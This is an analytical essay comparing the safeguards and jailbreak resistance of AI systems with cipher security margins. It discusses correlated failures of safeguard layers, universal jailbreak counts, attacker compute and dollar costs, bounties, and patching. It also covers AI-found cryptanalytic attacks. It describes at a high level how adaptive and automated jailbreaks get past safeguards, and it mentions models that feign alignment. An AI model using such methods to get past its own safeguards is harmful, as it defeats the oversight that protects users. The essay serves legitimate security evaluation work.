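For example, suppose two safeguards never fail on 80% of harmful requests, and each fails half the time on the other 20%, the difficult ones. Each fails on 10% of requests overall, and multiplying those rates gives a joint failure rate of 1%. But both fail on a quarter of the difficult requests, which is 5% of all requests. An attacker who finds out which requests are difficult and sends only those gets past both safeguards a quarter of the time.

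Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions produced by different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure probabilities under two methods, then

average of θ_A × θ_B = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance can be negative, so two methods can do better than if their failures were independent, as long as each is strong where the other is weak. In the example, if a different 20% of requests were difficult for each safeguard, with no overlap, no request would get past both. This is the best theoretical argument for building a stack from different kinds of safeguard. A developer would still have to show that different requests are difficult for each one, because safeguards that look different may still have the same weaknesses.

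### Whether different kinds of layer fail separately

Yang's tests of safeguards for AI agents give some support to this argument. A set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4% of the actions it should have stopped. The rules and one of the two AI judges described earlier together missed 1.3%, almost exactly the product of their separate miss rates. The two judges together missed 5.2%, far more than the 1.1% expected from multiplying their rates.

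Using judges from different companies did not clearly help. Where Yang had reliable records of which model had answered, pairs of judges from different companies overlapped about as much as pairs from the same company. A developer who uses a competitor's model as a second classifier may therefore gain little independence between the two.

The fixed rules had a different weakness. They did not target actions involving cloud services and related systems, and they missed 52.9% of the actions of this kind that they should have stopped. Their failures may have had little to do with the judge's, but they still let through about half of what the judge missed. On another research team's test cases, the failures of rules and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

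Improving one layer may not improve the stack. Yang added rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth. But every additional action the rules stopped was one that at least some of the judges already caught, and the rules and three judges together let through exactly as many actions as before.

Yang's figures could change considerably with an adaptive attacker. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, tested a defence that combines stripping commands out of untrusted text with labelling each source by its level of trust. The defence raised the share of attacks resisted from 27% to 94% on a fixed set of prompt injections, and it resisted 87% under adaptive testing. Shkolnikov reports that the two parts fail on different attacks and work better together than either does alone.

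Similar questions arise when a developer combines several training methods in one model and regards each as a separate protection. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven AI safety techniques against seven general conditions under which such techniques might fail. Three fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI system's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one.

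In their analysis, all three techniques could fail under the same five conditions: a sudden or extreme jump in ability, a model that learns early to pretend to be aligned, later training that accidentally makes the model broadly harmful, tasks whose answers are as hard to judge as to produce, and training that generalises dangerously. A developer who counted the techniques as three layers would have little protection under any of these conditions.

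Other combinations looked better, and Dung and Mai suggest pairing debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with methods that detect and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dangerous generalisation is the only listed weakness that the two clearly share, although nobody knows how well debate would work in practice. The comparison is theoretical and exploratory. Developers can use it to decide which failures to look for together, but it gives no value for ρ.

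### Results from whole systems in 2026

Tests of a model without its filters can make known jailbreaks look more dangerous than they are. Xin, Chen and colleagues, in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested the full pipeline and found that nearly every jailbreak they tried could be detected by at least one filter. The 71% success rate in *STACK* is consistent with this, because that attack was designed for the pipeline.

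Maple and colleagues gave eight openly available models the same harmful requests with and without known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% on average, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked. These models may have refused because they recognised the form of the jailbreak, or they may have failed to understand the altered request. This comparison is a version of the bare-model test, and a developer would have to repeat it with each safeguard to learn what the layers add.

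The broadest comparison of large commercial systems is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four companies' flagship models with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations guided by experts. It called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

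| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 guided by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are good evidence that two of the systems resisted a large set of known attacks. But Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so they did not test the systems against the kind of attacker that defeated the pipeline in *STACK*. They say that passing their test doesn't guarantee security.

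Nobody can calculate a layer margin from these results either. The scores depend on the final answers, and a refusal could mean that one layer stopped the attack after four others had failed, or that all five would have stopped it. To count the layers that held, a tester needs to know what each one decided, including those that would normally never see the request because an earlier layer had blocked it. OpenAI's outside testers had some of this information because they could see the classifiers' verdicts.

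## Stating the margin as attacker effort

A tester can find out how hard it is to get a harmful answer from the whole system without knowing what each layer decided. A developer could therefore report how much computation, expert time or money the best known attack requires, instead of counting layers. Security engineers call this amount the work factor.

A work factor corresponds to a cipher's security in bits, not to its round margin. A developer who reports only attacker effort does not show how far known attacks are from succeeding, because an attack whose required effort is known has already succeeded.

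### Success rates on a cryptographer's scale

Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, a talk to security researchers, compared three fields by the chance of success that a good defence leaves to an attacker. Carlini, in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, repeated the comparison in 2021 with these figures:

| Field | Attacker's chance of success | Counts as broken at |
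|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 |
| Computer systems | 2^-32 (one in four billion) | 2^-20 (one in a million) |
| Machine learning | 2^-1 (one in two) | 2^0 (every time) |

An attacker who guesses a 128-bit key once succeeds with probability 2^-128, and by this measure an attack that doubles that probability is a break. Cryptographers are less strict in practice. The biclique attack reduces the effort of finding an AES-128 key by almost two bits, yet AES-128 is still the standard.

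The machine-learning figures referred mainly to image classifiers, which attackers fool by changing a picture slightly. A defence that failed half the time was considered good. Carlini, who has since helped to improve the seven-round attack on AES-128, had good reason to put the figure so low. He and three colleagues had tested 13 defences published between 2018 and 2020, and had reduced the classifiers' accuracy under attack to roughly 0% in every case. He thought the field was more like cryptography before Shannon than cryptography in the 1990s.

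The best current systems do much better than 2^-1 against attacks prepared in advance. The seven-layer stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested let through 2.3% of attacks, or about 2^-5.4, though it also refused most harmless prompts. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,000 random combinations of techniques. If the sample is representative, they can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of such combinations work, or 2^-8.4. But there are more than 10^8 possible combinations, so 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist.

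Adaptive attackers have kept much of their advantage. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time. The papers that introduced those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

For AI defences, the number of attempts also matters as much as the success rate, because a small chance per attempt adds up. A chatbot user with a 2% chance of getting past the defences on each independent attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. By contrast, someone who makes a million guesses at a 128-bit key has only about one chance in 2^108 of finding it.

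### Counting the computation an attack needs

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs. For a language model with N parameters (the numbers set during training) that processes L tokens (short pieces of text), the approximate count is

operations ≈ 2 × N × L

A 250-token reply from a model with eight billion parameters takes about 4 trillion operations. The total for an attack includes the operations used by the target model, any other model the attacker runs, and the model that judges whether the attack worked.

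In each trial the attacker has up to ten steps and stops at the first success. For each number of steps, Ehghaghi and colleagues calculate the share of trials that have succeeded so far, which they call the risk, and the average number of operations used. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve. The curve gives a single figure, the "compute to 50% risk", which is the lowest average number of operations at which at least half of the trials have succeeded.

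Three attacks were each tested on 200 harmful requests. The first needs a lot of compute and a copy of the target model, the second needs a moderate amount of compute, and the third needs little. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of operations, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets. Tulu 3 has eight billion parameters and Qwen3-4B has four billion.

| Model | Costly attack | Medium-cost attack | Cheap attack |
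|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before any fine-tuning | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3, after the first stage of fine-tuning | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, final version | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

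The low-compute attack reached 50% success on Qwen3-4B with 21 trillion operations, but a developer who had tried only the high-compute attack might have concluded that nobody could reach that rate. Extra safety training increased the compute needed for the low-compute attack by 16% and for the medium-compute attack by 43%, but it made the high-compute attack much more successful. Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after its first stage of fine-tuning, and later training halved the compute needed for the low-compute attack.

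"Not reached" means that the attack did not reach 50% success within the budget of ten steps. The higher-effort attack succeeded on 36% of requests to Qwen3-4B in those ten steps. If every request had the same chance of success at every step, it would pass 50% after 16 steps. If the remaining requests were much harder, it might never reach 50%. The table entry is the same in both cases, so it depends on the budget and the threshold as much as on the model. With a threshold of 30%, the table would give a finite figure for this attack. The lower-effort attack on Tulu 3 after its first stage of fine-tuning only just reached 50% in ten steps, and with a slightly smaller budget it would probably have counted as "not reached".

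The shape of the curve can help distinguish these cases. When Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared the compute-intensive attack on a small model and used it against a larger one, success rose quickly and then levelled off at about 15%. Although a different attack could still do better, they concluded that more computation would not have helped this one.

Larger models can look safer on this scale simply because each pass through them takes more compute. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for the more compute-intensive attack, but the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters and so needs about 15 times as many operations per pass. Some of the added resistance was real, since this attack's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. For the less compute-intensive attack, the compute needed rose only 2.8-fold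 and the success rate hardly changed.

An average can also hide easy targets, and an attacker who can choose the target needs only the effort those take. For Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, the effort needed for the easy attack varied about fivefold between categories of harm, with cybercrime taking much less than harassment. Evans had shown the same problem with images. One attack needed 60,378 queries on average to fool a classifier of small photographs, but an average of only 15,795 for the 20 photographs that took the fewest.

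All the finite figures in the table lie between about 2^43 and 2^49 floating-point operations. Aumasson calls a cipher broken if an attack takes around 2^80 operations, and a trial encryption takes more work than a floating-point operation, so by a cryptographer's standards all these attacks are practical. Even the compute-intensive attack took only three to ten hours on one graphics processor for all 200 requests, or one to three minutes each, so computation is not what limits such an attacker.

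These models had no filters or account monitoring, and none of the three attacks adapted to a defence. A developer could draw the same curve for a complete stack, then repeat it with each layer removed. The change in attacker effort would show how much each layer adds, without anyone having to decide whether the layer was defeated.

### Prices and expert hours

Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in dollars, using roughly this calculation:

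cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

The cost estimates are adjusted for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer chances than ten different ideas. They assume an attacker who tests each candidate on a few requests and pays for a full test only if it looks promising. For the four areas other than biology, the estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures depend heavily on how sensibly the attacker spends, since one who gave every candidate the full test would pay roughly five to eleven times as much for the same result.

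The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any area, or for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. In each of these cases, the estimate was "more than $14,200". Like "not reached", this figure reflects the extent of the search. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least that much, if a universal jailbreak exists. An attacker with a better method might spend less. Timm and colleagues also assume that the attacker already has the tools, and they recommend using the figures to compare models rather than as actual prices.

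*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, reports that the cost of jailbreaking varies more than a hundredfold between models. An attacker who needs a capable model, but doesn't care whose, can choose the cheapest to jailbreak. One company's expensive safeguards then offer little protection if a rival's equally useful model costs $102 to jailbreak.

Computing costs do not include the time of skilled people. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse and apply it to the earlier system. Experts needed more than seven hours for the later system and had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The institute expected a novice to need far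 longer. It had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

The improvement was uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's team of attackers, put attacker effort at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A single figure for "the system" would hide this thirtyfold difference, which arises partly because developers build some safeguards for only one kind of harm.

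The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team had broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. The earlier figure was seven hours, but the difference doesn't show that safeguards had become weaker, because the two results concern different systems and different kinds of misuse. It's also unclear whether both figures measure time in the same way. For example, if three people work for two hours each, they spend six expert hours in two hours of elapsed time.

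Different methods can also give different impressions of the same model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in either of their searches. OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the two tests, but the methods also differed, because FAR.AI had excluded attacks that adapt to the target.

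Developers could publish such figures themselves. OpenAI gave refusal rates when it described Astra's safeguards in September 2026, but not expert hours. It also said it was working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks. The relevant figure is the time testers take to find the first universal jailbreak, which could be six hours even if they spend 3,000 hours on the system in total.

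Expert hours are harder to interpret when software does much of the searching. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developing such a tool may take months, but after that each new jailbreak needs little human time. Counting hours only after the tool is ready leaves out most of the work, while including its development overstates the effort needed for the next jailbreak.

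### What bounty prices can show

Some developers offer bounties to people who report a way past their safeguards. If someone claims a bounty, the payment is a rough upper limit on the cost of finding that jailbreak, since the finder presumably thought the reward was worth the effort. The limit is rough because people also take part for reputation or enjoyment, and some spend more than they earn.

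An unclaimed bounty is much weaker evidence. Suppose a developer offers $20,000, and a skilled tester thinks she has one chance in ten of winning it. The offer is worth $2,000 to her, or 20 hours of work at $100 an hour. If a jailbreak takes 100 hours to find, or $10,000 of her time, she will probably give up long before finding it, even though the bounty is twice that amount. So the developer can't conclude that an attack costs more than $20,000.

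The bounty's terms matter too. If only the first finder gets paid, the expected reward falls as more people join. Someone who wants to misuse the system, or can sell the jailbreak for more elsewhere, has no reason to report it. A developer could get a better estimate by keeping the system and rules the same and raising the bounty in steps until someone claims it. Even then, the final bounty would be an amount one successful participant was willing to accept, not the lowest cost at which anyone could find a jailbreak.

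### One discovery, many uses

The effort stated for an attack on a cipher usually applies to one key. An attacker who performs 2^100 operations to recover a key has to repeat most of that work to recover the next. One exception is the early seven-round attack on AES, in which the long list of possible sequences doesn't depend on the key, so an attacker could prepare it once and reuse it. But the attacker would still have to collect new data and run a new search for each key.

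A universal jailbreak can be expensive to find and almost free to use again. Davies compares it to a recipe. If D is the cost of discovery, n the number of uses and u the cost of each use, then

cost per use = D/n + u

Suppose a jailbreak costs $50,000 to find and attackers use it 1,000 times. If we ignore u, each use costs $50. If recovering each cipher key cost $50,000, recovering 1,000 keys would cost $50 million.

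The two fields also count different kinds of effort. In a cipher's work factor, cryptographers count only the effort of running an attack. They assume the attacker already knows the method, so they leave out the research needed to invent it, which perhaps took years. If AI developers followed this convention, a known universal jailbreak would have a work factor of u, which may be a few cents. The hours and dollars in the tests above were mostly spent on discovery, so a developer shouldn't compare them with a cipher's 2^128.

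A developer can respond in a way that a cipher's designer usually can't, by changing the system while people are using it. This limits n. If attackers use the jailbreak 100 times a day and the developer takes ten days to block it, they get 1,000 uses. Faster patching raises the cost of each use:

| Time until the patch | Uses | Discovery cost per use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 10,000 | $5 |
| 10 days | 1,000 | $50 |
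| 1 day | 100 | $500 |
| About 2.4 hours | 10 | $5,000 |

This calculation assumes that every patch forces the attacker to start again, but a patch that blocks only the exact wording of a jailbreak may leave the underlying idea intact. Suppose the developer patches after every 100 uses, and adapting the jailbreak costs $5,000 each time. For 1,000 uses, the attacker pays $50,000 to find the jailbreak and $5,000 for each of nine adaptations, a total of $95,000, or $95 per use. If each patch had required a new discovery, the cost would have been $500 per use. A developer therefore needs to know how much it costs to get around a patch as well as how quickly patches are made.

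Safeguard layers affect different parts of this sum. Refusal training and classifiers mainly raise D. Account monitoring can raise u, because the attacker has to replace lost accounts. If a new account costs $100 and lasts for 20 uses, monitoring adds $5 to the cost of each use. Monitoring can also reduce n by alerting the developer to a jailbreak that nobody has reported.

OpenAI says it has a rapid-response programme that investigates new jailbreaks around the clock. OpenAI also retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which guards against an old attack working again after an update. Neither measure gives a value for n unless OpenAI also reports how long jailbreaks stay usable.

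A more drastic remedy is to withdraw the model, which stops further misuse at once but also denies access to legitimate users. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic made the model available worldwide again on July 1, with the jailbreak addressed.

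The institute points out that developers can't patch weaknesses in open-weight models once people have downloaded the parameters, and that users can switch off any separate monitoring. An attack can then be reused without limit, so the discovery effort per use approaches zero.

Patching also comes too late to stop an attacker who needs only one answer and would pay $50,000 for it. Rapid patching is more useful against projects that need help over weeks, because the attacker may lose access before finishing.

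### Attackers with better models

The discovery cost, D, can also fall while the defended system stays the same. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models as attackers and tested more than 600 attacker-target combinations. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

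Attack success declined gradually as the target's capability score approached the attacker's, then dropped sharply once the target's score was higher. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that the capability gap between attacker and target matters more than the attacker's ability alone, and predict that human testers will become less effective against future models.

This result is less comforting for a system already in use, because its ability stays fixed while attackers get better models. The UK AI Security Institute put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones at the end of 2025. People can cheaply remove the refusal training from an open-weight model, so a leading system could face an unrestricted attacker of about equal ability within a year of its release.

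No one has established how fast this lowers the cost of finding a jailbreak. If the cost halved every six months, a jailbreak that costs $50,000 to find today would cost $3,125 in two years. Spread over 1,000 uses, the cost per use would fall from $50 to about $3. Attacks on ciphers get cheaper too, but an attacker's progress against a fixed AI system may depend on how quickly the whole AI industry improves.

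The evidence that more capable targets resist attacks better is mixed. Using attacks from a public competition, the institute found that models' ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. It attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them. Panfilov and colleagues partly equalised that effort by giving all their targets the same safety instructions, but four early Llama models still resisted far better than their scores predicted. They attribute this to heavy safety training. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak, but should expect attackers to use the best models they can get.

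## What the record of new attack methods shows

A count of unbroken rounds and an estimate of attacker effort are both based on known attacks. Ciphers have a long enough history to test whether such figures also predict how a design will fare against later attacks, by taking a cipher's margin at some date and seeing how well it held up against methods invented afterwards.

### AES and ChaCha since 2000

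The margin of AES-128 has stayed at about three rounds since 2000, but attacking seven rounds now takes far fewer resources. *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (Jean, Derbez and Fouque, 2012) lists the best attacks then known, including its own, and the table adds the result of July 2026.

| Year | Operations for seven rounds | Chosen plaintexts |
|---|---|---|
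| 2008 | 2^117.2 | 2^112.2 |
| 2010 | 2^116 | 2^116 |
| 2010 | 2^110.2 | 2^106.2 |
| 2012 | 2^99 | 2^105 |
| 2026 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | 2^105 |

In 18 years the number of operations fell by a factor of between 60 million and 250 million, but nobody extended these attacks to an eighth round of AES-128. The attacks on AES-192 in the same list suggest why. AES-192 has a longer key, so slower attacks on it still count, and the best eight-round attack of this type took 2^172 operations. The eighth round therefore multiplied the work by about 2^73. If it did the same in AES-128, the 2012 attack would have to become 2^44 times faster to beat a full key search. This is only a rough guide, because the two versions expand their keys differently, but the 2026 improvement reduced the work by a factor of less than 2^10.

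In May 2026, the largest number of AES rounds covered by a distinguisher that works for any key rose from six to seven. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) described the seven-round distinguisher in *Key-Independent Secret-Key Distinguisher for 7-Round AES*. It needs 2^126.2 operations and as much data, and succeeds about 78% of the time. Key recovery attacks already reached seven rounds, so the security margin stayed at three rounds.

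ChaCha's record is similar. The best attack on seven rounds took about 2^238 operations when Aumasson proposed cutting the cipher to eight rounds, 2^148 when he reviewed the proposal in November 2025, and about 2^142 in 2026. The best attack on six rounds fell from 2^127 operations to 2^57. Analysts made the seven-round attack about 2^96 times faster but extended their attacks by only half a round.

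The main attack on seven-round AES belongs to a line of work that began in 2008, so the margin as it stood in 2000 held against a later method. The ChaCha attacks refine techniques that analysts already had, so they are a weaker test of a margin.

### Three ciphers that met a new method

The US National Security Agency designed Skipjack in secret, with an 80-bit key and 32 rounds. In 1993 five outside experts who had seen the design reported that there was no significant risk of a shortcut breaking it. The agency published the cipher in June 1998. Within a day, researchers had an attack on 16 rounds, and within months Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had one on 31 of the 32.

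Their technique uses impossible differentials, which never occur. Any key guess that implies one did occur must be wrong, so the attacker can discard wrong keys until few remain. Designers had mostly worried about differentials that occur too often. Skipjack has an impossible differential that spans 24 of its rounds. The attack on 31 rounds was only slightly faster than trying all 2^80 keys, and a decade later nobody had extended it to the full cipher.

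COCONUT98 came with a proof. Its designer, Serge Vaudenay, showed that no differential through the whole cipher has a high probability when averaged over the keys. In 1999 David Wagner broke it with the boomerang attack, using about 2^16 chosen texts and 2^38 steps of work. The attack doesn't need a differential through the whole cipher. It uses one for the first half, with probability p, and another for the second half, with probability q. The attacker encrypts two plaintexts, changes both ciphertexts in the same way and decrypts them. The expected difference between the results appears with a probability of about

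p² × q²

If p and q are both 1/16, this happens one time in 65,536, which is often enough to observe easily. Vaudenay's theorem was correct, but it didn't cover this attack.

MISTY1, which Mitsuru Matsui published in the 1990s, also came with proofs of resistance to differential and linear attacks, the two main types then known. The cipher has eight rounds and a 128-bit key, and it became an international standard. By 2014 analysts could attack seven of the eight rounds. In 2015 Yosuke Todo attacked all eight with the division property, a new way to calculate how many rounds a pattern can survive in the sum of many ciphertexts. His attack used nearly every possible plaintext and 2^121 operations, or 2^107.9 with slightly more data. A year later, Achiya Bar-On and Nathan Keller reduced the work to 2^69.5 operations.

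| Cipher | Unbroken rounds before | Later method | Unbroken rounds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipjack | 16 of 32 (June 1998) | Impossible differentials | 1 |
| MISTY1 | 1 of 8 (2014) | Division property | 0 |
| AES-128 | 3 or 4 of 10 (2000) | Meet-in-the-middle attacks since 2008 | 3 |
| ChaCha | 13 of 20 (2020) | Refined differential-linear attacks | 12.5 |

Four ciphers are too few for statistics, but MISTY1's margin did show that it was the one at risk. Skipjack is harder to interpret. Within a few months, analysts went from breaking 16 of its 32 rounds to breaking 31, so a margin of 30%, like that of AES-128, would not have been enough. Schneier's minimum of twice as many rounds as analysts can break would have required exactly 32, which was just enough. But the figure of 16 came from a single day's work, and a margin based on so little analysis is not very reliable.

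### The July 2026 results

Anthropic announced several attacks that a version of Claude called Mythos Preview had found. At first the model would not try to attack AES, writing that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied block cipher. A researcher told it to look for new ideas and gave it three further substantive prompts. Three days later it had found the central idea, and it completed the full attack after producing a billion tokens. The work cost about $100,000. Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking the result.

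The new attack removes one guess from the 2012 attack on seven rounds, a meet-in-the-middle attack that checks guesses of key bytes against a list prepared in advance. For one of those bytes, the attacker had to try all 256 values and consult the list each time. Claude found a way to consult it only once, using the structure of the AES S-box. The S-box replaces a byte with its inverse in an arithmetic of 256 elements and then applies a fixed, simple transformation. As a result, each value d behind the list and the matching value g that the attacker computes from the ciphertexts satisfy

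g = s² × d⁻¹ ⊕ s

where s is an unknown byte that is the same for the whole collection. If the attacker stores the inverses, the two collections differ only by one multiplication and one addition. Claude constructed a fingerprint of a collection that such changes leave the same, so the attacker can compare the fingerprints without knowing s.

Removing the guess cuts the work by a factor of 256, but the first version of the fingerprint took so long to compute that it cancelled this gain. Further shortcuts greatly reduced that computation, and the final attack takes 200 to 800 times less work than the old one, depending on how operations are counted. Nasr and Carlini also timed the main steps of both attacks on one machine. The new attack's steps ran about 360 times faster than those in the published version of the old attack, and about 115 times faster when they gave the old attack the same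 programming shortcuts.

The attack still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* calculates that transferring that much data at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years. If attacks are measured by the largest of their time, data and memory requirements, this version is no improvement. A rebalanced version reduces that maximum from 2^99 to 2^96.3, about sixfold.

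Nobody can run the whole attack, so Nasr and Carlini tested it on real seven-round AES-128 with two steps simplified. They built only the list entry that should match, and they used the key to pick out the rare pair of plaintexts that an attacker would have to search for. This simplified attack recovered all 50 keys they tried.

Claude exploited a publicly known structure, the inversion step in Rijndael's S-box. Rijndael's designers chose this S-box because it provably resists differential attacks and leaves little room for a hidden weakness. Bao and colleagues used the same step to speed up the same attack, in a paper that reached a public archive the day after Anthropic's announcement. They say that the step's properties were well studied, but that nobody had examined their use in attacks of this kind.

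Two other results turned academic attacks into practical ones. The attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds leaves a practical margin of 11 rounds, or 46%, and Anthropic is still working out how it extends to 14. Claude also recovered keys from six of Serpent's 32 rounds, which leaves a practical margin of 26 rounds, or 81%. Published attacks on six rounds had needed more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts and 2^90 decryptions. The improvements against Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 were less than tenfold.

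The most serious attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures let a recipient verify who sent a message. HAWK has no encryption rounds to count. Its security rests on the difficulty of finding a hidden transformation between two lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years in a NIST competition. Claude needed about 60 hours to find the attack, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a specialist in lattices.

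The attack depends on an extra symmetry of the lattice. A year earlier, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved in *HAWK* that anyone who knew such a symmetry could halve the scheme's security in bits, but nobody had a suitable one. Claude found one, though one copy of the model rejected the idea as infeasible before another made it work. Straznickas and Weis show in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that the attacker then has to find shortest vectors in only n/2 + 1 dimensions, or 257 for HAWK-512.

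Anthropic says the cost of attacking HAWK-256, the smallest version, fell from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, and the attack recovered keys in a few hours. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) objects that this pair of figures isn't in the research paper, which gives 2^62 and 2^38 by one method of counting and 2^74 and 2^52 by another. The Hacker News (2026) points out that HAWK-256 exists only for analysts to attack. For the versions meant for use, the estimated cost fell from 2^150 to at most 2^108 for HAWK-512, and from 2^288 to at most 2^182 for HAWK-1024.

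Those attacks are still impossible to run, and longer keys would restore the lost security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and according to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, the HAWK team concluded that any fix would make the scheme uncompetitive. Extra rounds would similarly slow AES, but they would not be needed until an attack got through the rounds AES already has.

### More effort or new methods

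The July results show how a margin holds up against much more effort, not against an unknown method. According to its working notes, which Anthropic (2026) published, Claude was asked to invent a whole new family of attacks on six-round AES. The brief gave five examples of such families: differential cryptanalysis (1990), linear cryptanalysis (1993), integral attacks (1997), the boomerang (1999) and the division property (2015). Claude instead improved a seven-round attack whose basic form dates from 2008.

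The cryptographer Matthew Green writes on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that the attack on HAWK contains no fundamentally new mathematics and applies known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before.

Four of the five attack families in that brief are older than the AES standard, so its designers could prepare for them, and its margin has been tested against few completely new methods. Biclique attacks, which appeared in 2011, reached every round at once, and AES survived them only because their gain over brute force was so small.

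Aumasson is confident that language models will not break any established cipher or hash function. He argues that:

- the overall construction of these designs is secure;
- apart from that construction, they have no mathematical structure to exploit;
- nearly all attacks on them are forms of differential cryptanalysis, which researchers have already explored extensively;
- finding statistical biases takes experiments, not only reasoning;
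- thousands of hours of attempts have mostly failed.

Two of these arguments are weaker than the others. The July attack on AES exploited the kind of mathematical structure that Aumasson says ciphers generally lack, although it didn't break more rounds than earlier attacks had. His definition of differential cryptanalysis is also broad enough to include impossible differentials, boomerangs and integral attacks, the methods that did so much damage to Skipjack, COCONUT98 and MISTY1, so an attack can wipe out a margin without belonging to a new class.

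Green agrees that ciphers are robust, because designers deliberately make them hard to untangle, but he is less confident about public-key schemes such as HAWK. These schemes need a mathematical structure that lets only the key's owner reverse a calculation, and he thinks too few people have studied such structures to rule out better attacks.

Anthropic warns against assuming that the models will stop improving. A year earlier, they could not break even the most basic ciphers. The company expects weaknesses to turn up in little-studied ciphers that protect real systems, and urges researchers to decide in advance what to do if a model finds such a weakness. This warning is compatible with Aumasson's confidence, since he was writing about the most heavily studied designs.

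### August to December 2026

The strongest later result against AES and SHA-3 came from China in November. In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents to produce 13 practical attacks on reduced versions of both.

One attack concerns hash functions that use AES-128. The agents found a seven-round collision in about nine seconds on a laptop, in a version of the problem that lets the attacker choose the function's starting value. This took about 2^32 operations, compared with 2^56 for the best earlier method. Practical attacks of this kind had previously reached only six rounds, so the practical margin for this use fell from four rounds to three. The attack doesn't help anyone find a secret AES key.

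The agents also found a collision for six rounds of a small version of Keccak, a public challenge that had been open for 15 years. Their attack took about 2^49.5 operations instead of 2^80. The challenge uses weaker settings than the SHA-3 standard, so the standard's practical margin of 19 rounds did not change.

All 13 attacks together cost less than $1,000 in model fees, not counting the computers that ran the heaviest searches. A small university group can afford such work. Each of Anthropic's main results in July had cost about a hundred times as much, but the tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't measure a fall in prices.

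Liu and colleagues found that models tended to give up when the literature described an approach as blocked. Claude's first response to AES was similar. In the Keccak project, a researcher falsely told the model that somebody had already solved the six-round problem. The model then dropped an unnecessary assumption, which led to the attack. Some rounds of a well-known cipher may remain unbroken because experts also believed the literature and didn't try to break them.

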